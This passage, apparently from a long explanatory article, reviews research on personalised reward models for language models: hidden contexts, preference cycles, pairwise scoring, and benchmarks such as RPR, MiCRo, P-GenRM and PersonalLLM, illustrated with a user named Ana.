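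A developer can detect that judgments depend on a criterion missing from the text. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one, then calculate how much of the variation the visible text explains. They tested this on a data set in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation for the helpfulness pairs alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs alone, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels identifying the criterion. The drop shows that a hidden criterion affected the judgments, but not which criterion applied to which pair.

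The distributions also make it possible to rank responses cautiously, using a pessimistic estimate of each one's score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. For Ana, the equivalent would be a medium-length answer, which is never badly wrong but isn't what she wants on any particular day. That is a reasonable hedge when the setting can't be recovered.

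### Wrong about the setting or wrong within it

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's error into a part that comes from misjudging the context and a part that remains when the context is right. Write Δ_z for the user's true reward gap in context z and p(z) for the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks the model's estimate of either. Then

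|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

where Δ is the average gap over contexts. The first sum is the error within contexts, and the second is the error in inferring them. If there is one true context c and the model guesses ĉ, the bound becomes

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Suppose the model estimates Ana's gap as +1.8 for the article and −1.7 for her own troubles, when the true values are +2 and −2. She then asks about her own sister. If the model correctly uses the estimate for her own troubles, its error is 0.3. If it uses the estimate for the article, its error is 3.8, of which 3.5 comes from using the wrong context. More preference pairs could remove at most the remaining 0.3.

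This suggests that when a model already predicts well within each context, more rankings of ambiguous prompts help little. Pitis and colleagues propose having annotators write down the context instead. The inference term is zero when the estimated gaps are the same in both contexts, so mistaking one context for the other does no harm. For example, knowing why Ana wants the capital of Peru would not improve the answer.

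More detailed contexts are not always better. A context could be as specific as "the preferred response is this one", which makes predicting the preference trivial but inferring the context as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that adding detail smoothly trades easier prediction for harder inference, and their experiments with purpose-built preference reversals give this some support.

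The bound comes from the triangle inequality, so the two errors can partly cancel, and reducing one may not reduce the total. The version with averages can mislead. A model with exact values for both of Ana's gaps and the 60–40 split has zero error by that measure, because the target is the average, +0.4, but it would still give her the long answer every time. The version with a single true context is the relevant one for one person with one question.

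### Cycles

When the setting that a preference depends on is missing, a scalar reward function assigns the wrong value, although a correct one exists. No set of scalar rewards can represent a true cycle, in which a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for the same prompt and in the same frame of mind.

Quite a simple rule can produce a cycle. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment with 98 economics students, who compared options that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the number of days with migraine. The researchers chose the values so that anyone who picked the option that was better on more attributes would go round in a circle. Chatbot answers can have the same structure:

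- Accuracy: A is best, then B, then C.
- Brevity: B is best, then C, then A.
- Warmth: C is best, then A, then B.

A user who prefers whichever of two responses wins on more criteria can have circular preferences. For example, response A might beat B on accuracy and warmth, B beat C on accuracy and brevity, and C beat A on brevity and warmth. Giving each user their own weights for the criteria can't reproduce this rule, because a weighted sum scores each response separately, while the rule counts wins within each pair.

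Records that look cyclic often have another explanation, however. One chooser who switches between consistent rankings can produce a cycle, just as pooling several people's consistent rankings can. If Ana ranks the answers ABC on a third of days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest, she will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to the choices that language models make.

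Repeated choices can distinguish some true cycles from mixtures like this. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. Ana's three moods give exactly 2. Rates of 0.9 each would give 2.7, which no mixture of consistent moods can explain. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, used this mixture model to reassess people whom an earlier study had examined for intransitive choices. They also used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also picks A over C at least half the time. Ana's choices violate this requirement even though a mixture of consistent moods explains them,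 so a researcher who used only weak stochastic transitivity would wrongly conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

Evidence from repeated choices suggests that true cycles are unusual. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, participants made each of ten choices fifteen times for art, brands and gambles. Their choices varied between repetitions, but those of most participants, including everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, and adds that mixing motivations in one test can create them.

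Some developers treat preference cycles as labelling problems. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for inconsistent clusters of labels, corrects them or gives them less weight, and then trains a Bradley–Terry model. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but if they come from a hidden setting, the pipeline removes or weakens some of the best evidence that the setting matters.

### Models that score pairs

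A model can represent a true cycle if it scores pairs of responses. The most direct way is to give a network both responses at once and train it to predict the winner. With 16 candidates, this takes 120 runs of the network, one for each pair, while an ordinary reward model needs 16. It is prudent to run each pair in both orders, for a total of 240 runs, because the order can affect the prediction.

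Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, bring the number back to 16. Their general preference model turns each response into a list of numbers and computes the score of a pair from the two lists, by a formula that changes sign when the responses swap places. In the smallest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the score of A against B is

s(A, B) = λ(x) · sin(angle of B − angle of A)

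where λ(x) is a non-negative strength that depends on the prompt. A response therefore beats everything in the half-turn ahead of it. Three responses at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, and with λ = 3 each beats the next with probability 0.93.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles they built from a data set with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% to 62.9% for Bradley–Terry models. Bradley–Terry models give each response a single score, which can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so they could not have exceeded about 67%. The result confirms that the model can represent cycles, but no person is known to hold the cyclic preferences used in the test.

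The circle has a weakness of its own. Suppose a fourth response is better than all three in the cycle. To beat them, it would need all three in the half-turn ahead of it, but a cycle has to go all the way round. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that two numbers per response are never enough for this case, and that for any fixed number some cycles leave no room for a response that beats them all. Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the cyclic score:

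s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A against B

A response with a high enough r then beats every response in the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which models pick the best of several responses, this hybrid scored 57.6% with a small base model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better general preference model. With a larger base model, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. The gains are small, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone's preferences are cyclic, so these results are weak evidence of how often users need such a model.

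Pairwise scores also make it harder to choose an answer, because every response in a cycle loses to another. Zhang and colleagues' training method favours responses that score well on average against the model's other responses. Huang and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, this means giving each one a third of the time.

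Both papers fit one model to everyone's choices. A personalised version could weight several pairwise scores differently for each user, much as reward factorization does with ordinary scores. But estimating the extra weights would require more answers from every user, and few users seem to have the pattern those weights would capture.

### Telling change and noise from a reversal

Ana's taste may also change. If she compares the long and short answers about salt twenty times in a year, and the gap goes from +2 to −2 halfway through as her chemistry improves, she will pick the long answer about ten times out of twenty, just as an indifferent person would. The order of her choices shows that her taste changed, with about nine long answers in the first ten and about one in the last ten.

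A system can follow such a change without learning new basis functions if the old ones can express her new taste. It has to re-estimate her weights from recent pairs, which seems feasible given Shenfeld and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20 answers. It is hard to decide how fast to discount the old pairs, because discounting them quickly helps the system follow the change but also loses good evidence about tastes that have stayed the same.

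Random inconsistency can look like a reversal when there are few choices. With one choice in each setting, a person who is indifferent to length will pick the long answer to the salt question and the short answer to the sister question 25% of the time, while someone with true gaps of +2 and −2 will do so 78% of the time. With five choices in each setting, we could require at least four long answers to factual questions and four short ones to personal questions. The indifferent person would meet this requirement 3.5% of the time, and the person with the reversal would meet it 79% of the time.

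The choices should alternate between settings. If Ana answered all the factual questions in January and all the personal ones in June, a change in her taste over those months would look just like a reversal between settings.

Repeating one ambiguous question is not enough to separate noise from a hidden setting. A rate of 57.6% could come from Ana's two strong preferences or from one weak preference with a gap of 0.31. Two comparisons in one sitting, each between a long and a short answer to her question about sisters, can help distinguish these explanations. She will pick the same length both times 79% of the time if her setting lasts for the whole sitting, but only 51% of the time if her choices are independent and noisy. This check requires a record of who made each choice, when, and in which session.

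### Asking the user or reading the history

A chatbot could ask Ana why she wants to know, or look at what she said earlier. How much that helps depends on what caused the contradiction.

| Cause | Asking the user | Reading the history |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden setting | Works if she knows the answer and will give it | Works if earlier messages reveal today's setting |
| Change over time | Works | Works if the records have dates |
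| True cycle | Can reveal a tie-breaker, but does not remove the cycle | Makes the cycle more certain |
| Random inconsistency | Does not help | Improves the estimate of her average taste |

The reply is largely right when the setting is hidden. One question to Ana would raise the chance of matching her choice of length from 58% to 88%, because her answer becomes part of the model's input and the context is no longer hidden. But her answer helps only if the reward basis includes a function that treats "this is for an article" differently from "this is about my sister".

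History is less dependable because the term covers both earlier messages in the same conversation and a store of past choices. The earlier messages may mention the magazine or the quarrel, but the stored choices mostly show Ana's usual tastes and the 60–40 split, not her setting today. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 preferences were enough to infer a user profile that helps across many prompts. Such a profile can include the fact that Ana's taste in length reverses, but it can't show whether she is writing an article this afternoon.

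Asking questions also has drawbacks. People may not want to explain a family quarrel or disclose their income to get a better answer. Slovic's work on constructed preferences also suggests that asking Ana directly how long an answer she wants may bring to mind different reasons from those that guide her when she compares two answers. It therefore makes sense to ask only when the likely settings call for clearly different responses.

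Asking Ana about a true cycle can help if she replies that accuracy matters most today, because the system can then choose on that basis. If she stands by all three preferences, she will prefer another answer to whichever one the system gives. If she chose at random, there was no reason behind her choice, though she may well give one if asked.

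## Experiments with preferences reversed on purpose

Ana has told the chatbot that her question about sisters is for a magazine, but the reward model still has to use that information. A model that has learned to score thorough answers highly might keep doing so whatever she says. To test this, researchers build pairs of responses whose correct order depends on a stated context, then change the context and check whether the model's ranking changes too.

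### Pairs with two right answers

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a data set of preference pairs in which each response is the better one under one of two contexts. A model that doesn't use the context can therefore do no better than chance. Only one earlier data set attached a context to each preference pair, and models could get 80% to 95% of its pairs right without the context.

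GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly all of the data, starting from about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, it chose two criteria from categories such as scientific rigour and humour, and wrote one response to suit each criterion. It then reviewed these proposals under instructions to expect most of them to fail, which left about 32,000. Next, for each criterion, it wrote a scenario of at most 100 words in which someone would care about that criterion, without mentioning the criterion itself. A last round of filtering left 10,167 pairs of responses for training and 1,000 for testing, each with two criteria and two scenarios.

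One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion calls for nutritional facts and history, and the second for the effect on the food industry. In the matching scenarios, a high-school student is either finishing a project for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition. Response A discusses vitamin C and the Canadian origins of the Hawaiian pizza, while response B discusses sales and supply chains. (Both are single paragraphs that promise an essay, which the filter evidently forgave.)

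The team checked the labels by judging 100 items of each kind without seeing the answers. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% of those for scenarios. They had made the choice easy for anyone who knew the context, because they preferred easy items to doubtful ones.

The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo excluded reversals like Ana's by ruling out criteria such as "level of detail" and asking for two unrelated criteria instead of direct opposites. In the pizza example, the context changes which attribute matters, but nobody who likes economics in one setting dislikes it in the other. One function for nutrition and one for economics would therefore be enough, as long as their weights could change with the context.

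The scenarios also describe reversals that nearly everyone shares. For example, anyone told about the nutrition class should choose response A. The data include no pairs of people like Ana and Dee, who want opposite things in the same setting.

### Reading the context

Pitis and colleagues tested reward models and general-purpose language models, most of which scored each response separately. The percentages below are the share of RPR test pairs that each of the selected models ordered correctly.

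| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 and 50.0 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral reward model after fine-tuning on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

All the models did much better with a context, and better with a criterion than with a scenario. For GPT-4 Turbo the difference was 15 points. A scenario is harder because the model has to work out what someone in that situation would want, whereas a criterion almost gives the answer. Ana's reply about the magazine is more like a scenario, so the last column is the better guide to her case.

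These accuracies can also overstate how often a model ranks a pair of responses correctly in both contexts, since a model that never changes its ranking is still right in one of them. A model with 75% accuracy is right in both contexts for between half and three-quarters of the response pairs.

Pitis and colleagues then tested models with contexts that explicitly told them to give poor responses higher ratings. They used people's choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A model that fully followed the instruction should disagree with people about as often as it normally agrees. Llama 3 Instruct (8B) barely changed, agreeing with people's choices 72.7% of the time without the instruction and 69.8% with it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, but would have fallen to about 28% if it had fully followed the instruction.

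These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Later papers have reused the data to test new reward model designs. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) used five of the categories, including humour and scientific rigour, to test reward functions extracted from ordinary preference pairs. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduced a broader benchmark, RABench, in which a reward model must score several responses according to a principle written in plain language. In both cases, someone still has to write down the criterion.

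### What fine-tuning changed

The last row of the table shows the Mistral reward model after fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples, about 20,000 of them from RPR. With scenarios, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 96.2%. The test items came from the same generator and filters as the training items, so some of this gain may come from learning patterns typical of GPT-4 Turbo's output.

The model's results on a collection it had not trained on are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, which another team built and in which the ranking of responses also depends on an added instruction. When Pitis and colleagues instead trained the model on 40,000 examples from a collection in which the context rarely changes the answer, accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell to 64.1%. Attaching contexts to the training data was not enough to teach the model to use them, and it learned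 more from examples it could not get right without reading the context.

Even after fine-tuning, the model only partly followed instructions to prefer bad answers. On Chatbot Arena, these instructions reduced its agreement with human preferences to 51.8%, from 77.2% without a context. A full reversal would have reduced agreement to about 23%.

The fine-tuned model also gained little when the context had to be guessed. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context for each Chatbot Arena conversation from the prompt and the two responses, the model's accuracy rose by only one point, to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, but that is an optimistic limit because the guessed context can give away the answer. The contrast still fits the division of error in the Pitis bound: once a model can follow a context, much of the remaining difficulty is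 finding the right one.

### From ArmoRM's gate to MiCRo's router

The fine-tuned model uses a single network to process the context and score the response. A router separates these jobs by choosing among several scoring functions. An early example is ArmoRM, introduced by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It learns to predict ratings on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then uses the prompt to give each objective a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. For example, safety should count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with algebra.

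Most of ArmoRM's objectives favoured longer answers, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple to remove any correlation with verbosity across a reference data set. That makes sense for a shared model with a bias towards length. Ana, however, would want scores to rise with verbosity for questions about salt and fall with it for questions about her sister.

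ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. But its gate has no information about who the user is, and its training needs ratings on each objective, which cost more to collect than simple choices. MiCRo, the 2025 system from Shen and colleagues, avoids the need for these ratings by learning K reward functions from ordinary preference pairs, without labels for which attribute decided each choice.

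In the first stage, MiCRo keeps an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model frozen and trains K linear functions on its embedding. A router with one hidden layer reads the prompt x and assigns weights f_1(x) to f_K(x), again non-negative and summing to one. The predicted probability of a choice is

P(A preferred to B) = f_1(x) p_1 + … + f_K(x) p_K

where p_k is the Bradley–Terry probability according to function k. Reward factorization adds up weighted scores and then converts the total into a probability, whereas MiCRo converts each function's score gap first and averages the probabilities.

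Training adjusts the functions and the router together to make the recorded choices more probable. A function that already predicts a choice well receives more of the credit for that pair, which tends to make the functions specialise. A penalty keeps the router from giving nearly all the weight to one function.

The functions specialised after training on RPR. One of the ten correctly ranked every test pair about clarity but only 28% of those about linguistic creativity, while another correctly ranked 28% of the clarity pairs and 95% of the creativity pairs. Pooled choices with no attribute labels can therefore yield functions that rank responses in opposite ways, as a router requires.

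### One Hedge update

The second stage adds the context to the router's input and retrains the router on a small batch of labelled choices while the K functions stay fixed. Shen and colleagues use the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for deciding how far to trust each of several experts. It lowers an expert's weight when that expert predicts badly:

new weight of k ∝ f_k × e^(−loss_k / τ)

Here loss_k is −ln p_k, where p_k is the probability that function k gave to the person's choice. The temperature τ controls how strongly one choice changes the weights, and ∝ means that the new weights are rescaled to sum to one.

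Suppose the router gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two reward functions, one favouring long answers and the other short ones. Ana says her question is for a magazine and chooses the long answer. The first function gives that answer a reward 2 points higher than the short one, and the second gives it a reward 2 points lower.

| | Favours long | Favours short |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
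| Probability given to Ana's choice | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Old weight × e^(−loss), with τ = 1 | 0.440 | 0.060 |
| New weight | 0.881 | 0.119 |

A training step moves the router's output for this prompt and context towards the new weights, which serve as the target. If the router matched the target exactly, the predicted probability of the long answer would rise from 0.50 to 0.79. A short answer chosen with the context "this is about my own sister" would produce the opposite target. After enough examples, the router could learn to send the two contexts to different functions.

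With τ = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, but the experiments used 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001, the update multiplies the weight of a function that gave the choice a probability of 0.51 by about 400 million relative to one that gave it 0.50, so almost all the weight in the target goes to whichever function gave the choice the highest probability. This may not be the most suitable function, because a function with larger scores gives the choice a higher probability whenever it is right. Training the router on many examples can average out some of these mistakes.

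### MiCRo's results

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on nine RPR categories and on HelpSteer2, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They built preference pairs from the ratings for each attribute separately, so the same two responses can be ranked in opposite orders under different attributes. The first stage used 23,500 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The second used 50 context-labelled examples per attribute, for a total of 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR.

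For RPR, the context was the written criterion. For HelpSteer2, it was one fixed description per attribute, so the router only had to distinguish five descriptions. The verbosity description specifies an expansive answer with extra context and examples, and none of the five specifies a short answer.

The main comparison covered these methods, with average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
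|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Several functions, fixed weights | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| HyRe, an ensemble reweighted with labelled test examples | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 71.1 | 84.0 |
| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| MiCRo's functions, reweighted by HyRe's method | 78.8 | 89.7 |

On HelpSteer2, MiCRo gained only two points over a single reward function, and it did worse on verbosity, at 85.1% compared with 88.2%. It gained 16 points on RPR, although ArmoRM did slightly better there with a larger model and much more detailed training labels. MiCRo's RPR score is 82.2% in the main results but over 84% in the text about the labelling budget, though both used 50 examples per attribute.

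Much of the advantage disappeared when the training data came from other sources. After training on about 700,000 general preference pairs, a single function scored 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo scored 81.1%. After training on HelpSteer2, the single function scored 77.5% and MiCRo scored 81.3%.

Two things probably helped a single function reach 80% on data designed to defeat it. First, Shen and colleagues put the context in front of the test prompts, where the frozen reward model could use it without a router. Second, they kept only nine of RPR's 40 categories. If one context for a pair falls in those nine and the other doesn't, the test includes only half of the reversal, and a model that ranks responses the same way in every context can do better than chance.

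The router also performs worse than the best of the functions it combines. Choosing the best function for each category gives an average of 92.1% on RPR, ten points above the full system. Using test scores to choose the functions inflates that average, but the gap is large in some categories. For creativity, the best function scored 90% and the router's mixture 63%, which rose only to 67% with 150 labelled examples per attribute. The single reward function scored 68%.

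In the other ablations, using too few reward functions reduced accuracy because they could not cover the range of preferences. Adding more did little harm in the first stage, but the router then needed more labelled examples to use them well. MiCRo reached 84.4% on RPR with a larger backbone of 8 billion parameters.

These results show that a few hundred labelled examples can teach a router to respond to a named criterion, but not that it can follow a particular person. The data don't record who made each choice, so MiCRo, like any router that lacks information about the user, could serve Ana or Dee but not both. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts are explicit and partly synthetic, while real users often leave their intentions unstated.

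### Writing new criteria for each request

MiCRo can only reweight functions it has already learned. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write new scoring criteria for each user and request. Its example is a user who prefers brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

The model, also called P-GenRM, reads the current request, the candidate responses, three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences. It first describes what this user probably wants in this situation. Then it lists criteria, gives each a weight, and scores the responses against them. For Ana, it could give brevity a large weight when she asks about her sister and none when she asks about salt. Its weights can therefore depend on the user and the prompt together, the most flexible arrangement in the earlier comparison of routers.

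Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the team has filtered them.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the chosen response higher. It also earns up to half as much for an evaluation that another language model judges faithful to the user's explicit preferences.
3. It practises on a growing proportion of difficult pairs, with a reward only for the correct result.

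At inference time, P-GenRM can generate several sets of criteria for the same request and average the resulting scores. It can also include scores based on the preferences of similar users, which it finds by grouping all users around 50 typical profiles.

Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on choices by real people, 131 from Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM. The 8-billion-parameter version predicted 72.7% of the Chatbot Arena choices and 65.3% of the PRISM choices. The strongest earlier personalised model, which uses one fixed description of each user, predicted 69.8% and 62.8%. Averaging 16 sets of criteria for the user with 8 from similar users raised P-GenRM's figures to 75.9% and 68.1%. Using only 8 sets from similar users gave 66.9% and 57.7%, so information about the particular person mattered.

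One comparison comes closer to testing whether the criteria need to change with the situation. The team gave o3 either a fixed description of the user or instructions to work out a new one for each request. Accuracy on PRISM was 58.5% with the fixed description and 63.9% with the new one. On Chatbot Arena the figures were 67.7% and 69.1%, a difference smaller than the standard errors. The instructions for the new description also asked for weighted criteria, so the PRISM gain may not come from adapting to the situation.

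Having only three past choices is a more serious limitation for Ana. With two settings, at least one has no more than one past choice, which is very little evidence for a reversal. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 72.7% with three, then stayed level with four. This suggests that three choices are enough to learn something about a person's usual taste, but it isn't evidence that they are enough to learn how that taste changes.

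Zhang and colleagues show one real user's criteria in two situations. When the user asks for music recommendations, P-GenRM gives helpfulness a weight of 30, factual accuracy 20 and fluency 15. When the user asks whether people are responsible for immoral acts, the weights are 30, 25 and 20, and a new criterion for philosophical engagement gets 15. The criteria change between the two situations, but no preference reverses. According to the written analysis, the user's concern for values "jumps to 30" on ethical topics, but values and tone then get a weight of 5, so the scores don't necessarily follow a plausible explanation of someone's preferences.

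In a further test, reward models ranked six language models by the quality of their answers to questions from the LaMP-QA benchmark. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those of three language-model judges, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. With only six items to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation on one subject by 0.057. The difference between the averages equals one such swap in one of the three subjects, so it is poor evidence that P-GenRM is better.

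### One user in unlabelled settings

None of these experiments follows one user whose preferences reverse between unlabelled settings. RPR and MiCRo supply the context but have no persistent user. P-GenRM has persistent users, but its tests don't separate out those whose preferences reverse, if there are any. Even its driving example depends on information that the request may not contain.

Pitis and colleagues ran a partial test of this with five synthetic users, each defined by a written profile. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the whole RPR test set in the role of each user. The fine-tuned reward model matched 80.3% of these labels with the profile and 52.8% without any context. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profiles from 2, 8 or 32 past choices, the reward model matched 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2% of the labels, respectively. These results are averages over all prompts, so they can't show whether any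 profile contained a reversal or whether the model followed it.

To learn a reversal from past choices, a model must track which response the user preferred each time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this on reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons as part of their input. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in selected comparisons and left the texts unchanged. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The earlier comparisons were still useful, since training accuracy on one data set was 97.1% with them and 48.4% without. The models seem to have relied on the texts and made little use of the labels showing which ones the user preferred.

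The 14% rate of changed predictions is low, although even a perfect model would not change them all, because someone with opposite tastes in style may still want correct answers. P-GenRM also takes past choices as text, but it may be less prone to this error because its training rewards it for interpreting them.

Wang and colleagues propose turning each past choice into a small change to the model's own parameters:

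change = η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected responses together with their prompt, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the change. Swapping the labels now reverses the change exactly. In tests, this raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points over earlier methods.

The method could learn some of Ana's reversal only if the difference between long and short in k depends on the prompt. If the difference is the same under both prompts, the changes from her choices about salt and about her sister cancel, and the model learns nothing from them. The same condition applied to frozen embeddings. Wang and colleagues did not test it with a user whose preferences reverse.

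Other recent benchmarks do not fill this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) derives training inputs by condensing each person's history into a short description of stable preferences, which could easily lose a preference that depends on the setting. *PairPref* (2026) is more suitable because it pairs a situation in which a language model should use a remembered preference with one in which it should set that preference aside. A model that always uses the preference, or never uses it, scores zero on the main measure. But the benchmark tests language models with memory rather than reward models, and it tests whether they set a preference aside, not whether they reverse it.

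A researcher could easily adapt the design by recording Ana's choices in both settings without labelling them, then giving the reward model a long and a short answer to each of two new prompts, one factual and one personal. The model would succeed only if it ranked both pairs correctly, so one that always ranked long answers higher would score zero instead of the 50% it would get if each pair were scored separately.

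## Experiments with synthetic users whose preferences are known

When a reward model mispredicts a real person's choice, the cause is hard to identify. The person may have clicked carelessly, the basis may lack a function they need, or the system may have estimated their weights badly. Synthetic users remove most of this doubt because a researcher writes each user's reward function. The researcher uses that function to label pairs of responses, then checks how much of it a method recovers. If the true function orders every test pair correctly and the fitted one doesn't, the error comes from the method or the amount of data.

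A synthetic user can also judge any new text, whereas records of Ana's past choices can't show whether she would have liked a newly written answer, or the same answer to a different question.

### Users made from ten reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark of this kind. They drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing collections and had eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They wanted the eight answers to be similar in quality and length, so that choosing among them would be a matter of taste. Ten existing reward models then scored every response. A synthetic user is a list of ten weights on those scores:

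r_u(x, y) = w_1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 RM_10(x, y)

This is reward factorization with a basis that the researcher already knows.

The usual alternative is to describe a person to a model and ask which response that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues found that users made this way agreed with each other too much: one response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for their own synthetic users.

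Zollo and colleagues also put survey questions to their synthetic users and compared the spread of answers with that of the American public. The similarity was 0.839 out of 1, higher than for any of the language models in the survey's original study. This compares populations, so it doesn't show that any one synthetic user resembles a person, and they don't claim that it does.

### LoRe's two thousand users

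Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM to test LoRe. They drew each user's weights over ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The sum of the squared weights measures how concentrated they are. This sum is 1 when one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when all ten share it equally, and its average is (α + 1) / (10α + 1).

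With α = 0.001, which Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", the average score is 0.99, so nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models. With α = 0.1, which they call "near uniform", it is 0.55. That label is misleading, because a user who splits their weight evenly between just two models would score 0.5.

For each value of α, the team created 1,000 seen users, whose choices trained the basis, and 1,000 unseen users, who arrived after training. Each seen user supplied 45 preference pairs, and each unseen user supplied nine. Every pair consisted of the responses that the user scored highest and lowest of the eight, which excluded pairs with similar scores. The test used 1,000 new prompts.

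For the very diverse users, LoRe correctly predicted 93.8% of the test choices, while a single shared model predicted 86.4%, so LoRe made fewer than half as many errors. PAL scored 85.7%, slightly worse than the shared model, which isn't personalised. LoRe's lead shrank as users became more alike, because a shared model then serves most of them well.

The formatting error that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's released code probably doesn't explain these results, although they did not repeat the PersonalLLM experiment. The shared model used the same embeddings as LoRe, so a leak as complete as the one they describe should have raised its accuracy close to 100% too.

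A later re-run is more troubling. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports LoRe doing worse than the shared model at every level of diversity. The paper's own method, variational reward factorization (VRF), beat both. Accuracies over seen and unseen users, in per cent, were:

| Users | Original test: shared model | Original test: LoRe | Re-run: shared model | Re-run: LoRe | Re-run: VRF |
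|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse (α = 0.001) | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Moderately diverse (α = 0.01) | 87.5 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Near uniform (α = 0.1) | 93.2 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 96.6 |

Bose and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen embeddings, while the re-run trained all of a much smaller language model. LoRe's advantage over a shared model therefore seems to depend on the set-up, even for users who fit its assumptions exactly.

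Because the users' reward functions are known, the re-run also helps to locate the problem. VRF keeps LoRe's formula and its rule on weights, but uses a network to infer the weights from the user's choices. It scored 95.3%, so the formula can describe these users, and LoRe's lower score must come from how it fits the basis or the weights. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues had a different weakness. It predicted 94.4% of the choices of very diverse users it had trained on, but only 81.1% for new ones. Seen and unseen users were near-copies of the same ten reward models, so a basis good enough for one group should have been good enough for the other. The drop therefore probably comes from how the method estimates new users' weights.

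### Sixty users with named tastes

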